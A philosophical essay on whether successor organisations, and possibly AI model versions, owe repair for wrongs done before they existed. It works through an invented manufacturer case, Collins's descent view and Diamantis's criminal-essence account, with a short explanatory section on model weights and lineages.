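# Must a successor repair wrongs done before it existed? Continuity, inherited benefit and taking responsibility, from organisations to AI models

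## What would it mean for a successor to owe repair?

A successor is an organisation, or an AI model, that comes after another and takes over some of its structure, assets, name or role. Companies merge and split, states secede and unite, and AI developers retire one model and release another under the same family name. Sometimes a predecessor harms people and disappears without making amends, and the victims or their children ask the successor for repair. Much of the philosophical writing on whether they have a claim concerns states. In *States' culpability through time*, for instance, Stephanie Collins (2024) asks whether present-day Australia can be to blame for Britain's invasion of the continent, which happened before an Australian state existed. Companies raise the same problem, and AI models raise a stranger form of it.

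### The Alder case

Real cases come with disputes about who did what, so it helps to have an invented one in which the facts are fixed.

Alder, a manufacturer, sells a product it knows is faulty, and its customers lose 100 million in total. Alder gains 60 million from the sales, spends 20 million of that, and breaks up without repairing anything. Birch takes Alder's name, procedures and most of its staff, and has 30 million. (It is called Birch here only to tell the two apart.) Cedar, which knew nothing about the fault, receives the remaining 40 million of Alder's gain as a gift. Dogwood buys one of Alder's factories at a fair price. By the time the customers ask for repair, years later, nobody from Alder's time remains.

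Alder spent 20 million of the 60 million it gained and gave the other 40 million to Cedar, so Birch's 30 million contains none of it. The customers lost 40 million more than Alder gained, because a faulty product can do damage that brings nobody any income, such as flooding a kitchen. Even if Birch gave up everything it has and Cedar gave up the whole gift, the customers would still be 30 million short.

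### What the customers might ask for

"Repair" can take several quite different forms. The UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2005) lists five. The Assembly drew up the list for gross violations of human rights and serious violations of the laws of war, but most of it also applies to lesser wrongs, such as selling a bad product. Restitution puts victims back where they were before, for example by returning their property. Compensation pays for damage that can be measured in money, including lost earnings and opportunities. Rehabilitation means medical and psychological care, and legal and social services. Satisfaction includes public apology, full disclosure of the truth and commemorations. Guarantees of non-repetition are reforms that make a second wrong less likely.

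Alder's customers might first want compensation, which is measured by what they lost, 100 million. They might instead ask for the return of the gains, which were 60 million when Alder held them and are 40 million now that Cedar does. The difference is easy to miss because private law also uses "restitution" for the law of unjust enrichment, which aims to take a gain away from someone who should not have it. Such a claim can succeed and still leave most of the customers' loss unrepaired.

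To explain the wrong, Birch would have to say what Alder knew, when it knew it, and why it went on selling. This takes records and honesty but hardly any money, and it may matter a lot to a customer who has spent years thinking the accident was her own fault. An apology requires more. The UN General Assembly's version includes acknowledging the facts and accepting responsibility, and accepting responsibility is awkward for a successor that did not exist at the time. Birch's managers can easily express regret that people suffered, as any stranger could. To apologise, they would have to accept the act as Birch's own, and they would need some account of why it is.

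If Alder's procedures let the faulty product through and Birch runs on the same procedures, reforming them protects Birch's future customers. Reform does nothing by itself for the people who lost the 100 million, though many victims care about it, and the UN General Assembly counts it as a form of reparation.

An organisation could owe one of these without owing the others, and arguments about successors go wrong when they treat a reason for one as a reason for another. Showing that Cedar should hand back 40 million would not show that it should apologise.

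### Blame and the duty to put things right

Culpability is deserving blame for a wrong. In Collins's account, an agent is culpable if it would be apt for others to feel resentment, indignation or anger towards it, and for it to feel guilt or remorse. An agent can deserve blame even if every possible critic would be a hypocrite, or if voicing the blame would do more harm than good. An organisation is culpable, in her account, if it was able to take moral reasons into account and failed, without excuse, to do so adequately. Alder fits this description because it knew about the fault and sold the product anyway. Culpability brings duties to apologise, make redress and seek reconciliation, and Collins thinks only culpable parties can owe these for the wrong itself.

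A remedial duty is a special duty to put a bad situation right. "Special" means that it falls on a particular agent rather than equally on everyone. The agent need not be to blame for the situation. An example from the philosopher Virginia Held, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, illustrates this, although Held uses it for another purpose. Three pedestrians come upon a man trapped in a collapsed building, with a leg wound that needs a tourniquet. They did not bring the building down, but they are the ones there. Held thinks that if they fail to organise themselves and he gets no help, they are responsible for that failure. So someone blameless for the original harm can have a duty to deal with it, and can become blameworthy by ignoring that duty. If Birch has a remedial duty to the customers and its managers turn them away, Birch commits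 a new wrong of its own.

In *Distributing States' Duties*, Collins (2016) names several connections that can single out one agent rather than another to relieve someone's plight. The agent may have contributed causally to the plight, or the plight may count as an outcome of its agency in some stronger sense. The agent may also have benefited, have some association with the victim, or simply have the capacity to help. Thom Brooks discusses a theory of this kind by the political philosopher David Miller, who applies it to nations. Miller starts from the claim that letting remediable suffering continue is morally intolerable, so we have to hold some person or collective agent responsible for relieving it. The connections then help to determine which agent that is.

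Miller's premise is persuasive where people are in desperate need. It is less persuasive in the Alder case, where most of the customers have presumably got on with their lives but are poorer than they should be. A duty to repair their losses needs a firmer connection to the successor than the claim that somebody must act.

### Why not leave the loss where it fell?

If Birch pays the customers 30 million, the payment moves the loss to Birch without reducing it. If lawyers and accountants take 5 million to arrange the transfer, the total loss grows by that amount. Economic theories of tort, the law under which victims sue those who injured them, start from this point. Shifting a cost is itself costly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003), so the economist asks when it is worth paying to shift one. Common-law judges have long had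 a similar rule of thumb, that a loss from an accident stays with the person who suffers it unless there is a reason to move it.

The reason for making Alder pay is obvious, since it knowingly made the mess. But the law does not always require knowing wrongdoing. Under strict liability, which covers activities such as blasting with dynamite, a person who injures somebody must pay however careful they were. Under fault liability, a person must pay if they took less care than a reasonable person would, even if they were incapable of doing better and nobody could fairly blame them. Courts already put losses on people who are not culpable, so Birch's innocence alone is not a sound objection to making it pay.

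Both rules apply to someone who did something, as the blaster and the driver did, but Cedar only received a cheque in the post. The customers therefore can't rely on the ordinary reason for making an injurer pay, and have to give another reason for holding a successor liable.

They can fairly reply that leaving things alone is also a decision about who bears the loss, and that the loss falls on people just as innocent as Cedar. The rule of thumb was for accidents, and this was not an accident. That reply seems right to me as a check on complacency, but it shows only that the customers should not have to bear the loss alone, not that a successor should bear it. New Zealand has an accident compensation scheme that pays victims from a common pool instead of leaving them to sue. A similar scheme could cover Alder's customers, with every taxpayer contributing a little. The UN General Assembly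 asks states to set up programmes along these lines for victims whose wrongdoers cannot or will not pay. Anyone who wants Birch or Cedar to pay has to explain why the money should come from them and not from the rest of us.

### Organisations as agents

So far the story has treated Alder as something that knows and decides. Some philosophers reject this, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute between those who think that only individual people can bear moral responsibility and those who think that some groups can bear it as groups. If the individualists are right, the culprits in the Alder case were certain managers, who have all gone. Their opponents reply that a company, unlike a crowd at a road accident, has procedures for making decisions and admitting members, and these can carry on while the members change. Collins compares an organisation's structure to a recipe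 that lays down how the parts must relate to one another. An organisation exists when people relate in that way, and it survives when any of them is replaced. To be a group agent, it must also have aims and beliefs distinct from its members'. In Collins's example, some ministers in a cabinet want a top tax rate of 50% and the others want 40%. They compromise, and the state's policy becomes 45%, which no minister wanted. On this view an organisation can be culpable when its present members are not, and they can act for it without confessing to any wrong of their own. When Kevin Rudd, as prime minister, apologised in 2008 for Australia's forcible removal of Indigenous children from their families, much of the wrongdoing had happened before he was born.

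### Models, weights and developers

The AI models at issue here are neural networks, made of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths, called weights, are numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the network an immense quantity of text, images or other data over weeks or months to produce a base model. In fine-tuning, they train it further on narrower data, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. In distillation, a student model is trained on the outputs of a teacher model, which can belong to a different company. Researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. A model version is one release with its own fixed set of weights, a lineage is the series of related models released under one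 family name, and the developer is the organisation that makes them. Because developers can fine-tune an existing model instead of repeating pre-training, a new version may be the old one with some further training, or it may be a model trained from scratch and released under the same family name.

The model is only part of what people use. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews academic papers and official documents and finds that they badly blur the line between "model" and "system". It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system adds other components, including an interface. GPT-5 is a model in this sense and ChatGPT is a system. This matters for repair because a developer can change the system without changing the model. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data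 behind GPT-3.5, the model that then powered it, and the service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the data may already have been embedded in the model, where changes to the service would not reach it. After any wrong involving AI, a developer could likewise fix the product but leave the weights unchanged, perhaps even in the next version.

A developer is clearly an organisation like Alder. It is much less clear whether a model version is also an agent that could do wrong, like Alder, or is more like the faulty product.

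### Three grounds

People who think that a successor owes repair for a wrong done before it existed have given three kinds of reason. The first, continuity, is that the agent that did the wrong persists in the successor, which has to answer for it. The second, inherited benefit, is that the successor profits from the wrong and so has a duty to the people at whose expense it profits. The third, taking responsibility, is that the successor makes itself responsible, by an act of will, for something it was not responsible for before. David Enoch argues in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* that a person can do this for the actions of a child or a country.

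## When is an organisation still the agent that did the wrong?

Nobody from Alder's time is left at Birch, but the customers' complaint was also against the firm that sold them the product, and a firm can continue after its staff leave. If Birch is Alder carrying on under the same sign, the customers are asking the firm that wronged them to pay, and Birch's managers can't object that another firm did it.

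Collins calls the position behind this the identity view. Her version concerns states, and in it international law settles when an earlier and a later state are the same one. A version for organisations in general goes like this:

1. An agent deserves blame for a past act only if it is one and the same agent as one that deserved blame for that act at the time.
2. An organisation can remain one and the same agent while all its members change.
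3. So an organisation can deserve blame for an act that took place before any of its present members joined.

"One and the same" means numerical identity. A woman of seventy is the same person as the seven-year-old she once was, even if they have little in common, whereas identical twins are two people however alike they look.

The argument has a gap, because its first premise gives a condition that an agent must meet to deserve blame, and meeting it may not be enough. The conclusion follows only if we add that blame, once deserved, stays with an agent until something removes it. Collins allows that adequate apology, redress and reconciliation may remove it, and Alder offered none of these. The premise also allows an agent to be blamed for what another agent did. If nineteenth-century Britain caused Australia's later treatment of Indigenous Australians, then Britain was to blame for it alongside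 Australia, and present-day Britain can still be to blame.

Philosophers who accept the first premise can still disagree about real cases. Janna Thompson thinks that states, corporations and churches persist through the generations, and that their responsibilities seem to persist with them. David Miller asks how many European countries still have the state that governed them in 1750, after changes of border and regime. He prefers to hold nations responsible, by which he means cultural groups. To settle that disagreement, we need to know what has to persist for an organisation to remain the same agent.

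### What has to stay the same

One candidate for what makes an organisation the same agent over time is its structure, which Collins likens to a recipe and which a chart or constitution may set out. She also compares an organisation to a table, which no longer exists if its legs and top are scattered across the room, even though every part is still there. The comparison helps less when the design itself changes, because organisations, unlike tables, can redesign themselves.

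Christian List and Philip Pettit emphasise procedures, especially formal rules for combining members' views into a group view. Collins adds informal procedures such as bargaining and command, and notes that organisations also have procedures for changing their procedures. A club whose rulebook requires a two-thirds vote for amendments can rewrite every line over fifty years and still be the same club, provided each change got its two-thirds. But two firms that adopt identical model bylaws on the same day are still two firms, so a procedures account must also require a continuous history of use.

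The philosopher Peter French argues that a company has an internal decision structure, made up of the lines of authority that settle who decides what and the rules and policies that make a decision the company's own. For an act to be the company's, it must both follow this structure and express the company's policy. The policies rest on a basic purpose, such as making cars or dog food. If a purchasing manager at Alder signs a properly authorised order for a boat that he means to keep, the order follows the structure but expresses no company policy. On this account, what persists over time would most naturally be the structure with its policies, though French later moved to a test of how far a company's present policies and procedures are causally connected to those behind the wrong.

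French, List and Pettit, and Collins in her comparison with the table, explain what makes a group an agent in the first place. Legal personality answers the question about time more directly, because a company is the same company for as long as it exists in law. In *Corporate Identity*, the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis (2022) infers what American criminal courts assume from how they assign liability. New owners, managers and internal controls make no difference to a company's liability. A merged company takes on the crimes of both its parents, and after a split both parts are potentially liable. Only something like the loss of its charter, or of all its assets, ends a company and its guilt. Diamantis calls this "a rather stubborn view".

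Territory is another possible test of whether a state is still the same agent, since both the Montevideo Convention (1933) and Max Weber include it in their definitions of a state. Collins has two good objections to this test. Under it, a state could shed its guilt by conquering new land, because its territory would have changed. An Indigenous people that won back its land would also inherit the guilt of the colonisers who took it. Territory can distinguish states that exist at the same time, but it can do little more.

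### The trait that caused the crime

Diamantis (2019), in *Corporate Essence and Identity in Criminal Law*, thinks courts use the wrong test of corporate identity and proposes another. His starting principle is that the state may punish only the person who committed the crime. Fingerprints and DNA make that easy to apply to human beings, but a company can change its owners, managers, premises, products and name. He therefore borrows Aristotle's distinction between accidental traits, which a thing can lose and still be itself, and essential ones, which it can't.

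He proposes that the essential trait of a criminal corporation, which he calls its criminal essence, is whatever trait caused it to commit the crime. A present-day corporation is the same offender if and only if it still has that trait.

To apply this, a court would first identify the trait that caused the crime, such as a culture of sales quotas with little regard for the law, or a hole in the compliance programme, the internal system meant to prevent and detect law-breaking. It would then look for companies that have the same trait today and check that they inherited it causally from the offender. Without that check, any unrelated company with the same trait would be guilty of the crime.

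Suppose Alder sold the faulty product because its sales director had the power to overrule the safety engineers, and Birch then took over Alder's procedures, including that power. On Diamantis's account, Birch is therefore the same company as Alder for as long as the power lasts. If Birch's board abolishes it, the account implies that no existing company is the one that cheated the customers.

There is also a difficulty unrelated to reform. Suppose Alder also bribed an inspector because of its bonus scheme, and Birch abolishes the sales director's power but keeps the bonuses. Birch is then the same company as the one that paid the bribe but not the same as the one that sold the product, although a single company did both. Diamantis's *Successor Identity*, a companion article on mergers and splits, addresses a similar puzzle about contracts by treating identity as relative to context, so that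 a successor can be the same company for contract law and a different one for criminal law. Diamantis could presumably say the same about separate crimes. But then being the same company would mean little more than being liable for a particular wrong, so it couldn't also be the reason for the liability.

### What people judge when asked

Diamantis ties identity to the cause of the crime because he wants a theory that fits people's intuitions. He distrusts his own, which he describes as poisoned by years of work on the subject, so he turns to experiments on ordinary people. Their sense of who deserves what gives criminal law much of its legitimacy.

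The main studies come from De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues (2015), in *Normative judgments and individual essence*. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. In their first study, 234 people each read about a band, a scientific paper, a nation, a university or a conference that had changed for the better or for the worse, and rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that it was no longer the same thing. The average was 5.67 after a decline and 4.99 after an improvement. People seem to assume that things are good at heart, so they see a thing that improves as closer to what it was.

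Their fourth study had 640 participants, who read about the Iserlohn Institute, a fictional school in Nazi Germany that taught both academic subjects and Nazi ideology. Half read that the school's real essence was the academic teaching, and half that it was the ideology. In the story, a new rector then abolished one kind of course or the other. When the essence was academic, agreement that the old institute was gone averaged 6.00 if the rector kept only the Nazi courses and 4.45 if he kept only the academic ones. When the essence was Nazi ideology, the pattern reversed, with averages of 4.04 if he kept the Nazi courses and 5.46 if he kept the academic ones.

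Diamantis takes the reversed pattern as his model. He argues that the most conspicuous thing about a company in a criminal trial is the flaw that led to the crime, so people will treat the flaw as its essence and see a company that gets rid of it as a new one. That is a lot to infer from the result, because De Freitas and colleagues told their readers explicitly what the essence was. In the first study, where readers had to decide for themselves, improvement disturbed identity less than decline did. If people think of companies as they think of bands and universities, they may well see a reformed Alder as the same company. Diamantis acknowledges that nobody had run these studies on business corporations, and that people's moral suspicion of companies might change the answer. The participants were also asked only whether the institute was still the same one, not whether it was still to blame.

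Later experiments make his view harder to defend. In *Folk Teleology Drives Persistence Judgments*, Rose, Schaffer and Tobia suspected that people care less about good and bad than about purpose. They added versions of the Iserlohn story in which the rector stopped all teaching and turned the institute into a Jewish aid organisation or a centre for chemical weapons research. On a scale where 7 meant that the old institute still existed, the 293 people who passed the comprehension checks gave an average of 4.24 when it went on teaching and 2.75 when it stopped. Whether the change was for better or worse mattered much less (3.83 against 3.15). A similar study of a rock band gave the same ranking. In causal models that Rose and colleagues fitted to further data on the two stories, the only direct influence on judgments of survival was whether the change fitted the thing's purpose.

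A manufacturer that takes away its sales director's power goes on manufacturing. If people judge a company's identity by its purpose, they will say it is the same company, and the intuitions Diamantis relies on will count against him. They would also say that a company that moved from kitchen appliances to insurance had ceased to exist, and it would be absurd if it could escape blame for the appliances that way. Purpose is therefore a poor test of guilt, even if it describes well how people sort objects. Two of the three experimenters also think that a superstitious tendency to see purposes everywhere has corrupted such judgments, so metaphysicians should ignore them.

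### Turnover, renaming, splits and mergers

If everyone at Alder leaves and new people fill the same posts, Alder survives on every structural, procedural and legal account. Diamantis agrees, because newcomers adapt to the rules and culture they find. Replacing much of the workforce at once might remove the flaw, but mainly by making other changes possible. A change of name, logo or headquarters matters even less. Diamantis expects ordinary people to see it as superficial, and courts already ignore it.

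Splits are much harder to judge. Suppose Alder divides into a northern and a southern company, each with half the staff and a full copy of its decision structure. If both are Alder, they must be the same company, because things identical to the same thing are identical to each other. But they have separate boards and can sue one another. If only one is Alder, nothing about the two companies explains which. If neither is, Alder has escaped blame by dividing.

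Diamantis answers with four-dimensionalism, the view that things extend through time as roads extend through space. Two roads can share a stretch of tarmac before they fork, and someone on that stretch is on both roads. In the same way, what looked like one company before the split was more than one, with a common early history. He concedes that this takes "some mental gymnastics". Collins thinks it leaves open the main question of which later stages belong with which earlier ones for purposes of blame.

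The trait account at least identifies an offender after a split, namely whichever part keeps the flaw, or both if both keep it. Diamantis cites a report that the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen, after its staff shredded documents about its client Enron, wanted to spin off its Houston office so that prosecutors could charge that office alone. The government insisted that the whole firm was responsible. Under his test, the court would have to find out whether the flaw behind the shredding was confined to Houston, which seems a better question than which company legally owns the office.

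Suppose that a larger and more careful company absorbs Alder and replaces all its rules. On accounts that identify an organisation by its structure or procedures, it is hard to see what is left of Alder. American courts would still hold the merged company liable, although the Justice Department has been willing to spare buyers that promptly find and report the misconduct, according to Financier Worldwide's *Inheriting the wind*. Diamantis thinks the offender no longer exists once the flaw is gone. On his view, if the flaw survives the merger, the careful company becomes liable for a crime it knew nothing about. He welcomes this, since it gives buyers a reason to look for flaws and to bargain for the cost of fixing them.

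Dogwood bought one of Alder's factories at a fair price. If the factory's managers went on letting sales overrule safety, as they had under Alder, the flaw passed causally from Alder to Dogwood. Read literally, Diamantis's test then implies that Dogwood cheated the customers. Dogwood certainly has a problem to fix, but it is very odd to say that it did what Alder did.

### Collins's objections

Collins doubts the first premise even for human beings. If being the same person means having the same body, then a murderer whose whole mind is uploaded to a machine becomes a different person, yet it seems right to go on blaming whoever wakes up in the machine. If being the same person instead means being psychologically continuous, then someone whose personality suddenly changes becomes a new person, innocent of everything the old one did, even if the change did not affect whatever led to the wrong.

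The philosopher Köhler replies that this counts against those accounts of identity, not against the premise, and that we should look for an account on which identity and blame do go together. Collins answers that such an account has proved difficult to find, and that Köhler's own takes on the problems of expressivism, roughly the theory that moral claims express attitudes instead of describing facts. Also, anyone who chooses an account of identity by checking where blame belongs can't then use identity to find out where blame belongs, which is what the customers needed to do. A better defence of the premise is that minds never actually leave their bodies, so it hardly ever fails in real life. That may be right about people, but companies and states split and merge all the time, so the reply doesn't carry over to them.

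Her objection to law is partly that it is too vague. According to a standard textbook, Brownlie's *Principles of Public International Law*, a state persists unless there is a "permanent displacement of sovereign power", and scholars disagree at length about what sovereign power is. But a vague test can still settle clear cases, and company law is much less vague, since a register shows when each company began and ended. This is a fair answer to the complaint about vagueness, but not to her other complaint, that philosophers don't defer to the law on whether a human being is to blame and have no reason to do so for states. Unlike human beings, organisations are partly created by law, but moral, social and political practices help to create them too. If Alder's directors dissolve the company on Friday and register Birch on Monday, with the same people at the same desks, the register will show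 two companies, but the customers would call the change a trick, and they would seem to be right.

Collins objects that, on the trait account, a company is no longer to blame once it reforms. She thinks remorse and guilt can still be fitting for a person whose character has changed completely, and that the same is true of organisations. Few people in Germany think the country's responsibility for the Holocaust ended when it stopped being the kind of state that would commit such a crime.

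Diamantis replies that people do say "I'm a different person now" when accused of an old wrong, and that we often give this some weight. He suggests that statutes of limitations, which bar prosecution after a number of years, partly reflect the same thought. He adds that fines on companies fall mostly on innocent shareholders and employees, and that a company can offend, keep the money and reform only once, because a real reform removes the tendency that made the scheme possible.

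None of these arguments fully supports Diamantis's rule. People who say "I'm a different person now" usually apologise too, and it would be ugly to say it instead of apologising. Statutes of limitations also protect offenders who haven't changed. Fines hurt innocent employees whether or not the company has reformed, so that argument would count against fining any company. Even doing it only once gained Alder 60 million. Diamantis accepts that his rule would weaken deterrence somewhat, and proposes heavier penalties for the companies that prosecutors catch in time.

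His best defence is that he offers the theory for punishment only, and he says in both articles that restitution to victims requires a different approach. Birch could then reform, escape a fine and still owe the customers their money. This answers the objection about compensation, but it also means that the customers can't use the trait account to argue for compensation, even against a Birch that hasn't reformed. Collins's objection still seems to me to succeed for apologies, because an apology depends on blame.

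Collins mentions Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor who fell to his knees at the memorial to the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising. The state he led had a new constitution and governed only one part of a divided country. Hardly anyone thought he was kneeling for another state's crime, yet it is difficult to name a single trait, territory or legal person that had stayed the same since 1943. She concludes that blame doesn't require numerical identity, and replaces that requirement with her descent view.

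## Can blame pass to a successor that is a different organisation?

On Collins's descent view, Birch can be to blame for what Alder did even if the two are different organisations. She holds that blame for an act passes to a later state to the extent that the later state developed, in the right way, from whatever in the earlier state led to the act. Other philosophers had already separated blame from identity, but she extends the idea to states that are clearly not the original wrongdoer. The main difficulty is saying what counts as developing "in the right way".

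### How blame descends

To apply the view, one looks for what in the organisation produced the wrong. Collins calls these agential resources, which are the organisation's structures, procedures, values, decisions, attitudes and character. The attitudes include some that its leaders would sincerely disown, such as racism that shows only in whom a state notices and whom it neglects. At Alder, the resources that produced the wrong might be the sales director's power to overrule the engineers and a habit of treating complaints as a nuisance.

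Those resources must have given rise to the "nature, style, or type" of the successor's central resources. Influence alone is not enough, because a state that raises its import tariffs affects many other states, and they are not to blame for the tariffs. If Birch had taken only its expense forms from Alder, no blame would pass, because expense forms are not central to either organisation. The wrong itself need not have had any later effect, so a successor can be to blame for a massacre that changed nothing in later history, as long as the successor grew out of the resources that led to the massacre.

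The successor must also endorse the central resources that came to it in this way. This condition protects a state that has them only because of threats it could not reasonably have resisted. The successor need only endorse its present way of doing things, not the old way or the wrong itself. If Birch turns Alder's sales culture into a safety culture and is proud of it, Birch meets the condition. So reform does not clear Birch of blame, whereas on Diamantis's account it would.

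Every change must also be endogenous, meaning it follows the organisation's own procedures, values and customs. Collins imagines an earlier state with policy A and a later one with policy B. She asks whether the route from A to B began with the earlier state's resources and departed from them only in ways that the resources in force at the time allowed. Rules for changing the rules count too, so an organisation can change a great deal through permitted steps, and can even permit a part of itself to leave. Changes that outsiders impose are part of the outsiders' history.

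Descent is stronger the more of the successor's resources come from the earlier organisation's, the more central those resources are, and the more firmly the successor endorses them, which Collins measures roughly by how few circumstances would lead it to change them. The stronger the descent, the greater the blame, although Collins offers no way of weighing these three factors against each other. Blame is also judged separately for each act. If a state splits in two, and what led to one of its crimes shaped only the northern half, the southern half is not to blame for that crime.

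### Must the successor resemble the wrongdoer?

Collins's view looks a little like Derek Parfit's account of how a person continues through time. A middle-aged woman shares hardly any memories, beliefs or intentions with herself at five, but the five-year-old shared many with the six-year-old, who shared many with the seven-year-old, and so on. Parfit calls this overlapping chain psychological continuity. Collins's stream also runs from moment to moment. She departs from Parfit because his links consist of the very same beliefs and intentions lasting from one stage to the next, which raises the questions about sameness that she wants to avoid. His continuity also connects a whole person to a whole earlier person. After a split, both halves would be continuous with the original, so we could not blame only one of them for a particular crime.

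Peter French's later test, set out in 2017, is a closer rival. It requires past and present policies to be similar as well as causally connected, an idea that comes from Andrew Khoury. In *Individual and Collective Responsibility*, Khoury imagines a terrorist organisation that splits in two in the chaos after an attack. Each half believes the other is dead, keeps the old structure and aims, and still approves of the attack. Both halves seem fully to blame, though they can't both be the original organisation.

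Collins would agree with Khoury about the terrorists, but not about another of his examples, a car maker that installs software to cheat emissions tests. Fifty years later, the company has replaced the structure and policies behind the cheating, apologised, offered proportionate restitution, and become the greenest manufacturer in the industry. Khoury judges it less to blame than it was, because none of the attitudes that produced the cheating remain. But the apology and restitution could also explain that judgement, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the changed attitudes. If the company had improved without ever contacting the people it cheated, it would be much harder to feel that fifty years of good behaviour had settled the matter.

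Khoury's most uncomfortable case, a group exactly like the SS that turns by small steps into a group exactly like Oxfam, is meant to show that being the same collective is not enough for blame. The descent view seems to imply that the charity is to blame as long as every step followed the rules in force at the time. That verdict seems less harsh if one imagines a survivor writing to the charity and being told that it no longer holds the relevant attitudes. On Collins's account, the charity can still clear itself through apology, redress and reconciliation, but not through improvement alone.

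She objects to French first that a test of similarity would clear present-day Germany of the Holocaust, as Diamantis's test would. Her second objection is that French's test could spread blame between two companies that traded with and copied each other for decades, since they could be causally connected and much alike even though neither grew out of the other. Scharding (2018), reviewing *The Moral Responsibility of Firms*, which contains French's chapter, reports that for French changes in a firm can raise its responsibility as well as lower it. If the reason is similarity, a company that reformed and then relapsed would become more to blame for the original wrong when it relapsed, though it would be more natural to blame it for the relapse.

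### Australia

Collins thinks present-day Australia is beyond doubt to blame for the Stolen Generations, the Indigenous children whose removal Rudd apologised for. On her account, the blame passes down because the Australia of 1924 used its own procedures to produce the Australia of 1925, and so on to 2024. The verdict is credible, but it barely supports her view over the identity view, which explains the blame equally well because nearly everyone agrees that Australia has been one state throughout. She uses the case mainly to ask why, if blame can pass down through a century of small changes, it should stop at the date when the state began.

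That date is hard to find for Australia. British colonists landed in 1788, and the six colonies stayed under the British Parliament for more than a century. That parliament passed the Australian Constitution in 1900. Litigants could appeal from Australia's High Court to the Privy Council in London until 1975, and Britain gave up its power to make law for Australia only in 1986. The British monarch still appoints the Governor-General. Collins adds, following Aileen Moreton-Robinson, that Australian ideas of heroism, ownership and belonging have British roots, and that those roots are racist and imperialist. She tentatively concludes, subject to what historians find, that Australia is to blame for Britain's invasion.

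An Australian government that blames Britain for earlier wrongs owes its own authority to a law that Britain passed. The constitutional history is the stronger half of the case because one can check each step. The claim that a present-day idea of ownership "grew out of" an imperial one is much harder to check.

Collins says that Australia is not to blame for Britain's particular actions in Canada, because the decisions behind them, such as encouraging people to settle there, presumably made no difference to Australia. Yet she thinks Australia and Britain share the blame for British imperialism in general, which also lay behind those actions. She is inclined to say that Australia is to blame for what Britain did in Canada when it is viewed as imperialism, but not when it is viewed as policy towards Canada. She admits that this is tricky and needs more history. Her answer leaves it unclear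 whether Australia owes people in Canada an apology.

The Alder case raises the same problem. If the sale came from "putting sales before safety", Birch inherits a share of the blame for every reckless thing Alder did. If it came from the decision to go on selling that particular product, and Birch has never sold it, Birch may inherit nothing. Research into Alder's records could show how general the habit was, but would not settle how general a description to use when assigning blame.

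### Breakaways, revolutions, puppets and copycats

When two provinces secede from a state that has committed a wrong, all three resulting states can be to blame for it, so a province does not escape blame just by leaving. This is a clear advantage over the identity view, under which one of the three has to be the original state. Similarly, if Alder divides into a northern and a southern company, nobody has to decide which of them is Alder. Each could owe the customers a full apology, though the customers lost their money only once.

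A state that comes out of a revolution escapes blame for the old state's wrongs only if the revolution completely bypassed the old state's resources. Collins thinks this rarely happens, presumably because revolutionaries tend to keep the courts, the tax offices and many habits. If revolutionaries who did make a complete break later revive the old regime's values, they are to blame for the revival, perhaps all the more because of what they fought against, but not for the old regime's crimes. The descent view gives an odd result if two dictatorships both tortured prisoners, and rebels overthrow one and keep nothing of it, while the opposition in the other wins an election under the dictator's rules and rewrites the constitution using its own amending clause. The second new state is then to blame for the torture and the first is not, even if the second one's ministers were among the prisoners.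 One can reply that the blame belongs to the state and not to the ministers, but it is still odd that the state formed peacefully bears more blame.

Collins also holds, surprisingly, that if one state invades another and installs a puppet government, the new regime is to blame for the invasion, because its central resources came from the invader's. Most of the population is not to blame, and a government in exile does not become guilty of its own country's conquest. The verdict depends on the endorsement condition, which willing collaborators meet and ministers acting at gunpoint don't. Even willing collaborators are more obviously to blame for collaborating than for the invasion. Blaming the regime for the invasion becomes more plausible if the invader withdraws and the regime chooses to carry on.

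Janna Thompson discusses a case in which a neo-fascist group commits an atrocity and puts out a leaflet calling for more. Some young people act on the leaflet in the group's name, believing that they are working for its cause. Thompson denies that they are responsible for the first atrocity, as most people would expect, and Collins agrees, because the second group did not evolve out of the first.

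The answer in this case depends heavily on what "evolve" means. If the leaflet had been a manual, with a command structure, an oath and instructions for setting up a new cell, a cell founded on it would look like a branch. Collins's test, which asks whether the route to the new group started within the old one's procedures, separates the manual from the leaflet. But there could be cases in between, such as a handbook that a member wrote without permission, or a cell whose founder had once attended a meeting. The term "morphing" doesn't help us decide those cases, because it only names an answer we have already reached.

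### Germany and imposed change

Collins holds that any good account must imply that Germany is to blame for the Holocaust. Hers does so provided that Germany changed itself. But the Allies defeated Germany, governed it, and kept the power to approve or reject West Germany's constitution. She notes that between 1945 and 1949 the German stream ran through a nation rather than a state. This explains how the stream could survive without a state, but not how far Germany itself made the changes of those years.

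Her defenders can say that Germans drafted the constitution and that much of the old civil service and law survived the war. They are probably right that the break was not complete. But Germany's degree of blame would then depend on how much the occupiers did. If new archives showed that American officers had dictated every clause of the constitution, Germany would surely not owe less of an apology for Auschwitz, so the judgement about Germany does not depend on endogenous change.

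The condition is reasonable, because without it a country that an invader remade by force could inherit the invader's guilt. But it might be enough to say that outsiders can neither force their own blame onto an organisation nor remove the blame it already has. That would keep most of Collins's view of invaded states without making Germany's case depend on who drafted what.

### From states to companies

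Collins limits the view to states. She argues that it does not make children guilty of what their parents did, even though parents shape their children, because babies are not agents. They become agents only after years of being shaped by many things, so no stream of agency runs from parent to child, whereas a state is an agent from the start.

Companies look more like states in this respect. When Alder opens a subsidiary, the subsidiary starts with a board, a rulebook and a business plan that Alder's own board approved. If two of Alder's engineers resign and start a rival firm, they may do everything the way Alder taught them, but Alder did not decide to create the firm, so it is closer to a child or to the copycats.

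Birch is harder to place, because the answer depends on how it got Alder's name, procedures and staff. If Alder's directors voted to hand them over, the change was endogenous and Birch inherits nearly all the blame. If a court-appointed liquidator sold them, an outsider made the change, and the descent view seems to clear Birch, or at least to reduce its blame. The same people would be following the same rules in either case, so the customers could fairly ask why it should matter who approved the transfer.

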